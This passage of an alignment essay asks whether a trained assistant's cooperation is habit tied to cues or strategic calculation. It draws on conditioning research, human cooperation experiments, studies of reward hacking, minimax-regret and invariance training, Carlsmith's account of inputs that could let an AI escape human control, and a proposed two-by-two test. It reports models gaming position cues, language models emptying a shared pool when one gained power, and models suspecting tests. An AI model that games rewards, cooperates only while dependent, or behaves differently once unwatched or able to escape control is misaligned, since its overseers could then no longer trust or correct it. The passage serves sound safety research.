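Moving the rats had the same effect. Steinfeld and Bouton trained them in one box until pressing was a habit, and found that it was goal-directed in a different box. Behaviour that was already goal-directed stayed so when the box changed. An assistant of this kind could pass a test in the old office, where it would keep lending even when it gained nothing, but start to weigh what it would gain or lose in the new one. To find out whether its lending was strategic, a tester would have to test it in both offices.

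### Renewal

Animals gradually stop responding to a cue when the reward no longer follows it, a process called extinction. The response can return if the surroundings change, an effect called renewal. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes how experimenters create different surroundings, or contexts, by changing features of the box such as its floor, walls and smell. *SSCC TD*, a paper on computer models of conditioning, uses an experiment by Bouton and Peck as a test case. Animals received 40 pairings of a tone with food in context A, then 28 tones without food, which one group received in context B. Back in context A, such animals typically respond to the tone again. According to *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, researchers have reported renewal in humans, rodents and pigeons.

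The Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain part of this if we count the context as a cue. Suppose the tone now has a salience of 0.4 and each context 0.1, with the other values as before. Training in A gives the tone a strength of 80 and context A a strength of 20. In B, the total starts at 80 and extinction brings it down to zero, taking 64 from the tone and 16 from context B. This leaves the tone at 16 and context B at −16. When the animal returns to A, the total is 16 + 20 = 36, so some of the response comes back. In an unfamiliar context C, the total would be 16.

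If training and extinction both take place in A, however, the associative strengths of the tone and the context both fall to zero, and the rule predicts no response anywhere else. Bouton's laboratory has observed renewal in that arrangement too. Extinction must therefore leave more of the original learning intact than the rule implies, and Bouton concludes that it suppresses the response in a particular context without erasing what was learned. The same is true of punishment, since animals that have stopped responding because of electric shocks may start again when the context changes.

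Bouton concludes more generally that what an animal learns second tends to depend more on context than what it learned first. If this also applied to the assistant, and developers trained it to lend after it already tended to hoard, hoarding could return in the new office without any further reward for it. If the assistant learned generosity first, the same principle would favour lasting cooperation. Good behaviour in the training context would not show that an earlier tendency to hoard had gone, just as the language models behaved harmlessly after corrective training until a prompt resembled the original harmful data.

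### Habits of cooperation

People often share money with strangers in anonymous experiments, where they have nothing to gain by it. In 2014 Rand and colleagues proposed an explanation called the social heuristics hypothesis. Cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, because they meet again, gossip and punish cheats, so it becomes an intuitive default. People carry this default into one-shot games, where it does not benefit them, unless they stop to think and notice the difference.

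In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand tried to create such habits in the laboratory. They randomly assigned sessions, with 96 participants in total, to one of two versions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In both versions, each player earned 4 units per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

| | Cooperative environment | Uncooperative environment |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for defecting against a cooperator | 5 | 6 |
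| Chance of another round with the same partner | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Rounds played | 53, over 10 games | 51, over 45 games |
| Later share given away in the dictator game | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Same measure in an online repeat | 27.4% | 16.5% |

The chance of another round determines whether cooperation earns more than defection. Suppose a partner cooperates until the other player defects, then never cooperates again. In the cooperative environment, defecting gains 1 unit immediately but loses 3 units in each of an expected seven further rounds, or 21 in total. In the uncooperative environment, it gains 2 units and loses an expected 0.43. Most participants learned to cooperate in the first environment and defect in the second.

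After less than 20 minutes of this, everyone played several anonymous one-shot games. In the dictator game, where the recipient has no say, participants from the cooperative environment gave away more than twice as much as the others. They also returned more to people who had trusted them with money (33.7% against 22.1%). Peysakhovich and Rand had adjusted the starting sums so that the cooperative group did not enter these games richer. In the online repeat, with 237 Americans, the recipients had taken no part in the earlier games, so dictators were not repaying former partners.

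The cooperative environment resembles training with a constant cue, because every round was likely to lead to another. When the rules then removed any prospect of a further round, the habit still affected what people did. This is evidence against the idea that people learn to cooperate only while the incentive lasts. But much else stayed the same, including the session and the currency. If human habits depend on context as the rats' did, they would be most likely to persist under these conditions.

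The experiment also had no group that skipped the first stage, so it can't show whether the cooperative environment raised generosity or the uncooperative one lowered it. People typically give 20 to 30% in a dictator game, according to Affonso's survey of released models. Both cooperative groups gave within that range, and both uncooperative groups gave less. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that the main effect may have been to weaken a habit people already had. Peysakhovich and Rand expect people from countries with strong institutions to resemble the cooperative group before any training.

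It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Participants did not learn the results of their one-shot decisions until the end, so they could not discover that generosity went unrewarded. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two studies in which people kept playing after a rule change made cooperation unprofitable. Cooperation fell sharply but took time to settle at a very low level. Not all incentives leave people with a cooperative habit, either. In another experiment they cite, adding communication, punishment or a fixed number of repetitions to a trust game raised trust almost entirely by changing what people expected of each other, and may even have weakened their willingness to trust for its own sake.

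McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018), in *Experience with anonymous interactions reduces intuitive cooperation*, studied the habits that people bring from daily life. Participants came to the laboratory twice, where they could share money with anonymous strangers and donate some of their earnings to charity. They shared and donated less the second time, McAuliffe explains in *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?*, a summary of the study. During the first session, nobody had thanked them for generosity or objected to meanness. McAuliffe leaves open whether they formed a new habit or thought harder about the second session. Either way, their giving fell with experience, whereas people who responded only to a cue of being watched would have given little from the start.

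### The time-pressure experiments

The social heuristics hypothesis also predicts that people will cooperate more when they have little time to think. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported this effect in 2012. They gave each member of a four-person group $4, doubled whatever the members put into a common fund, and divided the total equally among them. People told to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people told to wait at least that long.

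Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated this experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 participants. Contributions were 0.37 percentage points lower under time pressure, compared with 8.6 points higher in the original data. They were higher under time pressure, by 10.37 points, only when the analysis left out everyone who had broken the time limit, as the original analysis had done. But 65.9% of the people under time pressure had answered too late, and only 7.5% of the others had answered too early. Quick deciders tend to be more cooperative anyway, so dropping the slow ones from the time-pressure group raises that group's average contribution.

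The full comparison could understate the effect of real time pressure because most people in the hurried group did not actually hurry. Studies with better compliance have had mixed results. *Is intuition really cooperative?* addressed the compliance problem and found more cooperation under time pressure, but notes that none of 12 earlier studies by groups independent of the original team had found a positive effect. In *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, people under time pressure decided in about 5 seconds on average, compared with 28 for those told to wait, and contributed slightly less (6.20 against 6.50).

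Reviews disagree as well. Rand's own meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, pooled 67 studies and supported the hypothesis. *Altruism, fast and slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) combined 22 studies of altruism with more than 12,000 participants and found an effect of intuition very close to zero. *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2019) concludes that intuition favours self-preservation, meaning that people avoid being harmed and avoid harming others, especially when harming them might be risky. Such an intuition would depend more on other people's power than a general habit of cooperating would.

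These results mostly count against the claim that the habit works through fast, intuitive thinking. Peysakhovich and Rand supported that claim by showing that their treatment had a clear effect only on participants who got at least one of three trick questions wrong, but just 31 people got all three right. The carry-over from one game to another does not depend on this claim, because people could keep a habit of cooperating whether or not hurrying makes them more likely to follow it.

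### When the other side can refuse

In the ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the offer, which leaves both players with nothing. In the dictator game, the recipient cannot reject it, and typical offers are about 20 percentage points lower, according to Affonso's figures. In this case, cooperation weakens when the other side loses its power, as the argument about dependence predicts.

A selfish player could produce that entire fall by calculation. Suppose a proposer with $100 to divide expects the other player to accept $20 half the time and $40 95% of the time. Offering $40 is then more profitable, earning the proposer an average of $57 instead of $40. Without the veto, the most profitable offer is nothing. People know the rules and can work this out, much as Gemini 3 Pro may have worked out that nobody could retaliate in the last of ten rounds. The comparison between the games includes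 no training history, so it can't show that past rewards made the veto a cue for generosity.

*Habits of Virtue* varied the environment people had experienced earlier, and its results fit a mixture of habit and calculation. The earlier environment affected ultimatum offers, but less than it affected the other decisions. In an ultimatum game the other player can refuse, so even someone who has just learned to defect has a reason to make a decent offer, and habit has less influence.

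### Perceiving dependence

Syme and Balliet (2024), in *Psychological Adaptations for Fitness Interdependence Underlie Cooperation Across Human Ecologies*, offer a theory of how people recognise such differences. Fitness interdependence is the way that people's behaviour affects one another's survival and reproduction. It varies along four dimensions:

- how far the parties' interests conflict;
- how much each party's results depend on what the others do;
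- how unequal that dependence is, which is their definition of power;
- how far one party's behaviour changes the effect of the other's, which creates a need to coordinate.

The theory builds on a method that splits the variation in a player's results into parts due to the player's own choice, the partner's choice and the combination of the two. In an ultimatum game where the proposer can keep either $50 or $80 out of $100, the other player's decision to accept or reject changes the proposer's result by $65, averaged over the proposer's two options. The proposer's own choice changes it by $15, averaged over acceptance and rejection. In the dictator game, where the recipient has no veto, these figures become zero and $30. The proposer therefore no longer depends on the recipient, although the recipient still depends on the proposer.

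Syme and Balliet argue that people evolved to infer all four dimensions from uncertain signs (threats and arguments, for example, suggest conflicting interests) and to adjust their cooperation accordingly. They cite a model in which natural selection favours this ability only if interdependence varies enough to justify the effort of inferring it. Networks trained from scratch similarly need enough variation in interdependence to learn this ability.

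If they are right, people meet the premise that the learner can represent dependence. But their theory does not require anyone to have learned to cooperate in response to these signs. Someone who bargains harder after noticing that a partner has lost all leverage is using the information strategically. To show that reward had taught people to cooperate in response to the signs themselves, an experimenter would have to give two groups different histories with the same signs and then compare them under identical rules.

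### Evolved learners and trained networks

Animals and people do not learn by gradient descent on a network, although the Rescorla-Wagner rule resembles a gradient update in that both reduce an error by adjusting the weights of whichever inputs were present. Bouton doubts that existing reinforcement learning theories can account for two of his main results: that context helps to select between habit and goal-directed behaviour, and that habits form when rewards are predictable. These two results would matter most for the assistant's move to a new office, so applying them to that case is speculative.

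Participants' past experience also complicates the human experiments. They have spent years being rewarded for cooperation in some settings and exploited in others, and 50 rounds in a laboratory add little to that. A pretrained language model has learned about cooperation from text rather than from such experience.

People also keep learning during an experiment, so McAuliffe's participants may have become less generous because their generosity went unrewarded. But if the assistant's weights stop changing once the company installs it in the new office, it cannot lose the habit of lending through gradient updates. Any immediate drop in lending would have to come from how it responds to the new situation, whether because cues are missing or because it reasons about what it stands to gain.

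## Training and testing that separate dependence from reward

Designers can make cue-conditioned cooperation less likely by changing what earns reward in training, and they can test for it before they install the assistant in the new office. Both are harder when a system is so powerful that real independence would make it dangerous.

### Rewarding cooperation under independence

The most direct remedy is to add training episodes in which the assistant doesn't depend on anyone and still earns reward for lending. For example, it could have its own data or deal with programs that cannot affect it. Some episodes should also give it more power than its partners, because power brings temptations that self-sufficiency alone does not. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, groups of language models that preserved a shared pool of resources as equals often emptied it when one member could take everything.

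Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, rewarded language models for correct answers to multiple-choice maths questions. In one version of the training data, the correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn full reward either by solving the problem or by always choosing A. The other version used the same questions but varied the position of the correct answer. The researchers then tested the models on new questions with shuffled answers. A small model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) trained on the first version chose A about 99% of the time and got 26% right, roughly the same as guessing. The same model chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right when trained on the second version. Some larger models kept solving the problems even after training on the first version.

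Variation was less effective when it came later. Mishra and colleagues trained the affected models for another 200 steps with the answers in varying positions, and some recovered on maths. But on 50 questions from other subjects, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time, no less often than before. Longer retraining might have worked better. Brown and Young also found that maze agents kept values from an earlier stage of training. Designers should therefore vary dependence from the start if they can, and look for leftover conditions on tasks unlike those they used for the repair.

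### Minimax regret

Designers may not know which situations would reveal an unwanted condition, or may include too few of them. Minimax-regret training tries to find such situations automatically. Regret is the reward that a policy misses in a given situation:

regret = best achievable expected reward − the policy's expected reward.

Suppose one training request in 1,000 comes from a non-supplier, and lending always earns a reward of 1. The table compares two imperfect policies.

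| Policy | Lending to suppliers | Lending to non-suppliers | Average reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend mostly to suppliers | 98% | 2% | 0.979 | 0.98 |
| Lend to anyone | 97% | 97% | 0.970 | 0.03 |

Ordinary training maximises average reward, and non-suppliers are too rare to matter, so it favours the first policy. Minimax-regret training favours the second because it minimises the largest regret. In practice, a program called the adversary searches for situations where the learner's regret is high, and the learner then trains on them. As long as the assistant refused non-suppliers, the adversary would keep selecting their requests, however rare they were at first.

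An adversary that looked for low reward would be less useful than one that looked for high regret. It might choose requests too large for any assistant to meet. Every policy earns nothing on those requests, so regret is zero and there is nothing to learn.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimax regret protects against goal misgeneralization. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the minimum possible, its expected reward after any distribution shift will be within ε of the best achievable, provided that the adversary could have chosen the new situations during training. This is because a policy that can observe which situation it is in could have zero regret everywhere, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each situation, and therefore at most ε on average over any mixture of them. Unlike the guarantee for average reward, this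 one does not depend on how common the situations that reveal misgeneralization were in training. The guarantee weakens if the adversary is imperfect or the policy cannot fully observe its situation.

They tested the idea in three kinds of maze. Two resembled games used by Langosco and colleagues, one with cheese that was usually in a corner and one with keys and chests. In the third, the cheese was usually on a dish. When levels were drawn at random, the agents pursued the wrong goal until levels that separated the two goals made up about 10% of training in the corner and chest mazes, or 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded when these levels made up 1% of training, and some succeeded with a smaller share. The best method worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000. It created new levels by editing old ones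 and used a solver to calculate the highest reward available in each.

Designers rarely have such a solver, and the methods fell short without one or when there were too few revealing levels. Some adversaries could only replay levels they had already drawn, so very rare levels remained rare. When training contained no revealing levels, the editing method helped only if its edits could produce some. Likewise, an adversary that can change only the size and wording of requests will never produce an independent assistant.

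The other difficulty was estimating regret. Without the solver, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the highest reward the agent had ever earned on a level in place of the best achievable reward. In the maze with keys and chests, agents rarely earned a high reward by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimates were misleading and the editing method did worse than random sampling. The same could happen to an assistant that had never lent to a non-supplier. Its highest reward on such requests would be zero, the same as its current reward, so its estimated regret would be zero even though its true regret was 1.

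Later work confirms that estimating regret is a weak point. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, especially in large environments, and proposes one that identifies them better. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a problem with PAIRED, an early method that estimates regret by comparing the learner with a second agent. The adversary began to apply stronger forces to the learner while making the task easier for the second agent. This raised the estimated regret without creating a fair test of the learner.

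Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the revealing situations. If it is wrong there, minimax-regret training could do harm. For example, if the company scored the assistant only on finished analyses, lending to non-suppliers would count as wasted time. The adversary would then select the requests that the assistant had granted generously, and training would teach it to refuse them.

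### Learning to ignore unreliable features

Invariance methods use differences between training environments, such as offices, to train a learner to rely on features whose link to the right answer is the same in every environment. For example, suppliers might send 95% of the useful requests in one office and 60% in another, while a real use for the computing time justifies lending equally well in both. Invariant risk minimisation, a well-known method of this kind, looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

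These methods cannot remove a constant cue. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a linear model, no amount of data can identify the right features if a misleading feature has the same link to the answer in every environment. When the link varies, the data needed in their model is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how much the link varies, so halving the variation quadruples the data required. The assistant would therefore learn more from a few very different offices than from many similar ones.

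In experiments on the Waterbirds dataset, improving the data helped more than improving the training method. When bird and background were strongly linked in every environment, worst-group accuracy was 68% with ordinary training, 74% with invariant risk minimisation and 79% with a method that concentrates on the worst group. Removing the shared link raised accuracy with ordinary training to 84%, and the other two methods then added only two or three points. Results for photographs of faces were similar.

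Such methods have a mixed record more widely. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), well-tuned ordinary training outperforms many methods designed to cope with new environments. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compares its own method with existing ones on three benchmarks with misleading features, and reports that most of the existing methods generalised poorly and some did worse than ordinary training.

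With language models, designers can take a more direct approach and write two prompts that differ only in the feature they want the model to ignore. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applied this idea to reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The reward models became more robust when their training data included pairs of answers that differed only in irrelevant ways and were labeled as ties.

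Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tried to separate dependence from reward in reinforcement learning. They began with a model fine-tuned on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned people. They rewarded it for helpful answers to pairs of prompts that were identical except for a person's race or gender, which had no bearing on the request. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the answers more helpful but also more dependent on race and gender. The reward model gave higher scores to different answers for different people, and ordinary training never compared answers across the two prompts.

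Demir and colleagues' best method rewrites each answer to refer to the other person, scores both sets of answers under the same prompt, and penalises any difference between the average scores. It kept most of the gain in helpfulness, and three language models rated its answers the most consistent. But all the methods they tried only slowed the growth of the unwanted dependence. A simpler method, which penalised differences between the model's word-by-word predictions, did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse on open-ended answers. Similarly, designers who test only whether the assistant agrees to a request might miss differences in how much time it lends, or on what terms.

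Designers could pair each supplier's request with an identical request from a non-supplier and penalise the assistant for responding differently to the two. In the two-weight model, the cue changes the assistant's inclination to lend, v, by s·w₁, so a penalty on the square of that change pushes the cue weight towards zero. Most of the increase in v on supplier requests then has to come from the general weight, so the assistant would also learn to lend to non-suppliers, even though it never earned a reward for doing so. It could also avoid the penalty by refusing everybody, but it would then lose the reward for lending to suppliers.

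### Situations too dangerous to sample

All these methods need examples of independence, or at least convincing descriptions of it. The most important examples may be unavailable, for a reason the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). He calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI a real chance to escape human control. Developers cannot test the AI on such inputs, because they might not be able to undo a bad outcome. They have to train and test it on safe inputs and hope that its good behaviour carries over the first time it receives a dangerous one.

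Independence is a safe input for the office assistant because it can do little more harm than hoarding computing time. Real independence might be dangerous for a system that could manage without any human help. Safe inputs become scarcer as systems become more capable. Carlsmith points out that even a long conversation with a sufficiently manipulative superintelligence could be unsafe.

Developers can use stand-ins, such as simulated offices or false reports that the AI has gained power. But a learner that can tell a stand-in from the real thing can condition its cooperation on the difference. Suppose half the assistant's training requests come from real suppliers and half from non-suppliers in simulations, and lending always earns reward. If signs of a simulation are as salient as the supplier cue (s = 3), all weights start at zero and training stops when v = 4, the general weight ends at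 0.73. The assistant would then lend to real non-suppliers 67% of the time, compared with 60% if it had trained without the simulations and 98% if it could not recognise them.

Carlsmith doubts that developers can reliably fool an AI more intelligent than they are. Some opportunities, such as those that would follow from major technological progress, may be much harder to fake than to recognise as fake. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use, so a model could reasonably suspect a test even if the details were realistic.

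More direct ways of changing what a model believes might help. *Propensities Please* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents so that it does not dismiss a claim in a test as a trap. In principle, developers could use this method to convince a model that it no longer depends on anyone. However, Jose and Stastny found that a model trained on synthetic documents could consistently express a belief that did not guide how its behaviour generalised.

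Carlsmith does not conclude that the problem is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. And an AI has to behave well only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every conceivable one.

The example of Bob supports varying dependence in training. People trust a friend partly because they have seen how he treats those who can neither help nor harm him, such as children and strangers. If everyone Bob had ever met could punish him, his kindness would be much weaker evidence of how he would treat people who could not. People also understand one another through introspection and long experience, which help less with AI, but Carlsmith notes that developers can test an AI far more extensively than anyone could test a friend.

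He suggests a way to gather evidence from safe inputs. In his example, an AI could do most tasks better by pressing a button for extra computing power. Developers train it not to press the button, then see how it behaves with fans of sports teams that it has never dealt with. If it leaves the button alone with several new groups of fans, it will probably do so with the next. Similarly, designers could reward lending when the assistant has its own data, then test it when it has its own computers or income instead. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) offers some support for this approach. When models that process images and text were fine-tuned on more kinds of misleading feature, they became more accurate on kinds they had not seen, though less accurate on ordinary examples.

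Carlsmith acknowledges that gaining real power may differ from every change that developers can study safely. He also recommends that they avoid making an AI more capable while giving it dangerous new options, because greater capability may change its motivations in less predictable ways. If the AI is deliberately hiding what it would do, its good behaviour on safe inputs is weak evidence of what it would do on dangerous ones. Anthropic faced a milder version of the problem after its Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In a 2026 post, the company says it was not clear at first which kinds of safety training would work beyond the scenarios it had tested.

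### A two-by-two test

Moving the assistant to the new office removes both the dependence and the cue of dependence at once. A two-by-two test varies them separately, so the assistant receives requests with both, only one, or neither. The lending rates below are invented to show what three kinds of assistant might do.

| Assistant | Both | Cue only | Dependence only | Neither | Cue effect | Payoff effect |
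|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conditioned | 98% | 95% | 30% | 25% | 69 points | 4 points |
| Strategic | 98% | 30% | 95% | 25% | 4 points | 69 points |
| Unconditional | 98% | 97% | 97% | 96% | 1 point | 1 point |

The cue effect is the average change in lending when the cue is added and the dependence stays the same. For the cue-conditioned assistant, adding the word "supplier" raises lending by 68 points if the sender controls its data and by 70 if not, an average of 69. The payoff effect is the average change when dependence is added and the cue stays the same. For this assistant, the changes are 3 and 5 points, an average of 4. The strategic assistant shows the opposite pattern. Comparing only the old office with the new one could not distinguish the two assistants, because lending falls from 98% to 25% for both.

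The test works only if the assistant has evidence of the payoffs that is separate from the cue. If the word "supplier" were its only evidence of who controlled its data, a strategic assistant would lend when it saw the word and refuse otherwise, just as a cue-conditioned one would. The prompt could state which program can switch off the data, or the assistant could look this up in a table of permissions. The wording should be new to the assistant, since any phrase that accompanied reward in training might itself be a cue. It should also avoid the word "supplier", even to say that no dependence exists.

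Experimenters should check that the assistant has understood, for example by asking what would happen if it refused. But a correct answer would not show that its choices depend on that knowledge. One of Mishra and colleagues' models was trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A. On about 66% of test questions, it then reasoned its way to the right answer but chose a wrong option, usually A, according to a language model that judged its reasoning.

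Detecting small effects also requires many trials. With 100 requests in each of the four conditions, the standard error of the cue-conditioned assistant's payoff effect would be about 3.4 points, so an effect of 4 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 requests in each, the standard error would be about 1.1 points. Experimenters should also analyse each model separately. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* crossed ten payoff scales with five prompt languages. Language accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in cooperation when averaged over models, but differences in how models responded to language accounted for another 17%.

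A model may have responded to a cue before training, so a cue effect alone does not show that reward caused it. Mishra and colleagues therefore compared models with different training histories. They asked each model to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, and swapped the positions of the two options. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with the answer always at A, chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. The same model trained with the answer in varying positions chose killing 4% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. The first model had therefore learned to prefer the position rather than killing. An equivalent experiment on lending would run the two-by-two test on two copies of the assistant, one rewarded for lending only while it was dependent and the other rewarded for lending whether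 or not it was dependent.

A learned condition could still look strategic if reward had tied lending to the assistant's internal representation of being dependent, rather than to any particular word. Convincing evidence that a supplier had lost its power would then remove the cue, so lending would fall without any calculation about payoffs. Experimenters could detect this by keeping the dependence but making it irrelevant to the choice. For example, a supplier might still control the data but be unable to find out whether the assistant had lent to it. A purely strategic assistant that understood this would have no reason to lend, while one that responds to dependence itself would probably continue.
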